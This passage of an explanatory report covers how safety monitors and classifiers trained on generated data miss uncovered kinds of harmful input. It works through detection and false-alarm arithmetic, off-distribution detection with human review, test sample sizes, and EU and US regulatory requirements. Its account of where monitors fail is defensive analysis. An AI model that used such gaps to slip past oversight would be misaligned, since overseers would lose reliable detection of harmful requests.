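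Suppose a company trains a monitor to detect harmful requests, using generated conversations. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful conversations in a held-out generated set, and the company reports that figure. In use, the monitor receives 1,000 harmful requests, including 200 of kinds that the generator never produced.

| | Covered kinds | Uncovered kinds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
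| Caught | 760 (95%) | 80 (40%) | 840 (84%) |
| Missed | 40 | 120 | 160 |

The monitor catches 84% of harmful cases and misses 160, although the company expected it to miss 50. Three-quarters of the misses come from the uncovered kinds. Improving detection of the covered kinds from 95% to 99% would catch 32 more cases, while improving detection of the uncovered kinds from 40% to 70% would catch 60 more. The company's own test could measure only the first improvement.

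The result depends on the assumed 40%, which reflects how well the monitor's training transfers to the uncovered kinds. If the monitor caught 90% of the cases of those kinds instead, it would catch 940 cases in all, close to the reported rate. The results for high-stakes activation probes suggest that training can transfer this well for some concepts, but those for instruction following suggest that it often doesn't.

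### False alarms on harmless traffic

A monitor also makes mistakes on harmless conversations, which are usually far more numerous. Suppose the same monitor reads a million of them, and 50,000 are of kinds missing from its training data. If it wrongly flags 1% of the familiar conversations and 10% of the unfamiliar ones, it raises 9,500 false alarms on the first group and 5,000 on the second. Only about 1 alarm in 18 is correct. People who write in unfamiliar ways produce 5% of the harmless traffic but get about a third of the false alarms, so the monitor blocks or delays them far more often than others. Lowering the monitor's threshold would catch more harmful cases but also raise more false alarms.

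Generated training data can upset this balance even when it teaches the model something useful. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple trained a 300-million-parameter safety classifier on three public datasets, then on 10,000 generated examples. After the second round of training, its F1 score on ToxicChat, a set of prompts that real users sent to a chatbot, fell from 0.69 to 0.57. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, rose from 0.74 to 0.78.

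The classifier had become better at ranking real prompts, but its cut-off between safe and unsafe no longer suited them. F1 alone doesn't show whether it now missed more harmful prompts or raised more false alarms. A developer with labelled real prompts could choose a new cut-off and probably benefit from the better ranking. F1 rose by 2 to 4 points on the other three test sets, so a developer who hadn't tested on ToxicChat would have seen only improvement.

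Real harmless messages are often plentiful even when harmful ones are scarce, and a developer can train on them directly. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiments, probes trained on 1 to 10 spam emails did better with 1,750 harmless emails than with only as many harmless emails as spam. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless emails, the five best probes found 9 percentage points more of the spam on average with the larger set. On spam text messages, however, the same probes found 3 points less with the larger set.

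### Messages about health

In medicine, a missed emergency usually does far more harm than a false alarm, and a classifier with high overall accuracy can still miss many emergencies. Apartsin and Aperstein describe classifiers that sort generated accounts of patients' complaints on arrival at an emergency department. A fine-tuned DistilBERT was 96.4% accurate but found only 59.4% of the urgent cases, while a simple word-based classifier was 81.0% accurate and found 87.3% of them.

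If 60 of every 1,000 patients were urgent, DistilBERT would miss 24 of them and raise about 12 false alarms, while the word-based classifier would miss 8 and raise about 182. Which is better depends on how much time staff have to check the alarms. The error rates behind these figures come from generated complaints, so both classifiers could miss more urgent patients if real complaints include kinds that the generator omitted.

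The survey's study of medication questions, the only one with a test on real messages, had more favourable results. Adding generated examples of the rare critical questions raised one classifier's F1, averaged over the two classes, from 0.78 to 0.85 on real questions. The researchers knew which class was short of examples, and the rest of the training data was real.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and passing them to people

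Since developers can't list every kind of input, a common defence is to detect off-distribution inputs while the model is in use. A typical detector computes an embedding of each new input and measures its distance from the nearest training examples. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system abstains and passes the case to a person.

Suppose the pharmacy sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of messages of covered kinds and 60% of messages of uncovered kinds. Out of 1,000 messages, it sends a pharmacist 45 of the 900 covered messages and 60 of the 100 uncovered ones. The classifier sorts the remaining 40 uncovered messages and, at the 30% error rate assumed earlier, gets 12 wrong instead of 30. The pharmacist reads 105 extra messages and the pharmacy avoids 18 mistakes on uncovered ones, which is worthwhile if some of those mistakes would have been missed emergencies.

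Detectors have trouble catching inputs that resemble the training data but differ in meaning. A message about 20 tablets may lie very close to a training message about 2. If the model was trained only on generated data, a detector may also flag nearly every real message as unfamiliar, because all generated text carries traces of the generator's style. The developer can avoid this by measuring distance from a sample of real messages instead, which requires real traffic but no labels.

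The system can also abstain when the classifier's confidence is low, but this works only if confidence reflects accuracy. When Pham and colleagues let UniGuard abstain on uncertain cases, it still classified 73% to 78% of all cases on the three unfamiliar tests. A version without the penalty for unjustified confidence classified only 34% to 42%. Even the better version abstains on about a quarter of cases, so a service with a million messages a day would need people to read about 250,000. Reviewers also take time and make mistakes, and they may pay less attention if most of what they read is harmless.

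### Watching live traffic

After release, a developer can look for failures among real inputs. Reading only the cases that a monitor flagged will reveal false alarms but no misses, so people also have to read some of the cases it cleared. In the monitor example, 160 of the about 986,000 cleared conversations are harmful, so a reviewer who picked from them at random would find about one miss in every 6,200.

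Review is far more practical when the reviewer can choose what to read. A reviewer who could pick out the cleared conversations of unfamiliar kinds would have about 45,000 to read, and 120 of them, or one in 376, would be misses. An off-distribution detector can make that selection, though imperfectly. Complaints, accidents and corrections by staff are also useful sources, but they arrive after the model has failed. Monitoring therefore limits how long a gap lasts, but it doesn't protect the first people the gap affects.

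### How many real cases a test needs

The most direct protection before release is to test the model on labelled real inputs of each important kind. If the sample is small, a test with no failures is only weak evidence that the failure rate is low. If a model's true failure rate on some kind of input is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/n for reasonably large n.

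With 300 cases and no failures, the bound is about 1%. As a check, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300.

The bound applies only to the kind of input tested, and only if the 300 cases are a fair sample of it. Carers send 2% of the pharmacy's messages, so the developer would have to search about 15,000 real messages to find 300 from carers. If 60% of carers' messages are emergencies, finding 300 of those would mean searching about 25,000. Searching for words such as "mum" and "husband" would be faster but would miss carers who use other words. Generating 300 messages would be much easier, but the bound would then apply to generated messages rather than the ones carers send.

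Showing that self-driving cars handle rare hazards reliably can take an impractical number of miles. If a car meets a particular kind of hazard once in 10 million miles, Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles would include about 20 encounters. Even if the cars handled all 20 correctly, the failure rate could be as high as 14%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 3 billion miles with no failures.

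The case for synthetic data is strongest for rare, dangerous inputs. A simulator can show the driving system thousands of floods or loose animals without endangering anyone, and each failure gives engineers something to correct. But good results in simulation don't put a bound on the failure rate on real roads, because a car may handle every simulated elephant and still fail to recognise a real one. It is sensible to use simulation to search widely for failures, and the available real encounters to check whether simulated results predict real ones.

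### What the law and regulators ask for

European law will require developers of some systems to consider these gaps. Under the current text of *Article 10* of the EU AI Act, the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Developers must also identify gaps that prevent compliance, work out how to address them, and take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

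The article has no separate rule for synthetic data, so generated datasets have to meet the same standard. Developers can meet it with a combination of datasets, so real data could make up for what a generated set lacks. The article doesn't specify how much coverage is sufficient. It applies only to high-risk systems, and a classifier that screens messages to an ordinary chatbot may well not be one.

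These duties don't apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of Annex III uses, and medical devices as an example of Annex I systems. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

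The report by Reich and colleagues comes from an expert group convened by Britain's medicines regulator and the PHG Foundation, but it isn't official guidance. The group advises manufacturers of medical AI to rely less on synthetic data as the risk of the device increases, and says that in most cases their evidence shouldn't be purely synthetic. It also suggests extra monitoring after release to deal with the remaining uncertainty. The report focuses on tables of patient data and excludes images and free text, so its advice applies to scans and patients' messages only by analogy.

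The US Food and Drug Administration's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) makes non-binding recommendations for medical AI. MedTech Dive quotes its advice that manufacturers start by ensuring that validation data "sufficiently represents the intended use (target) population". In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the agency still planned to issue a final version. The advice concerns the data used to check a device, so a manufacturer that followed it would still have to show that a model trained on synthetic patient data works for the intended population.
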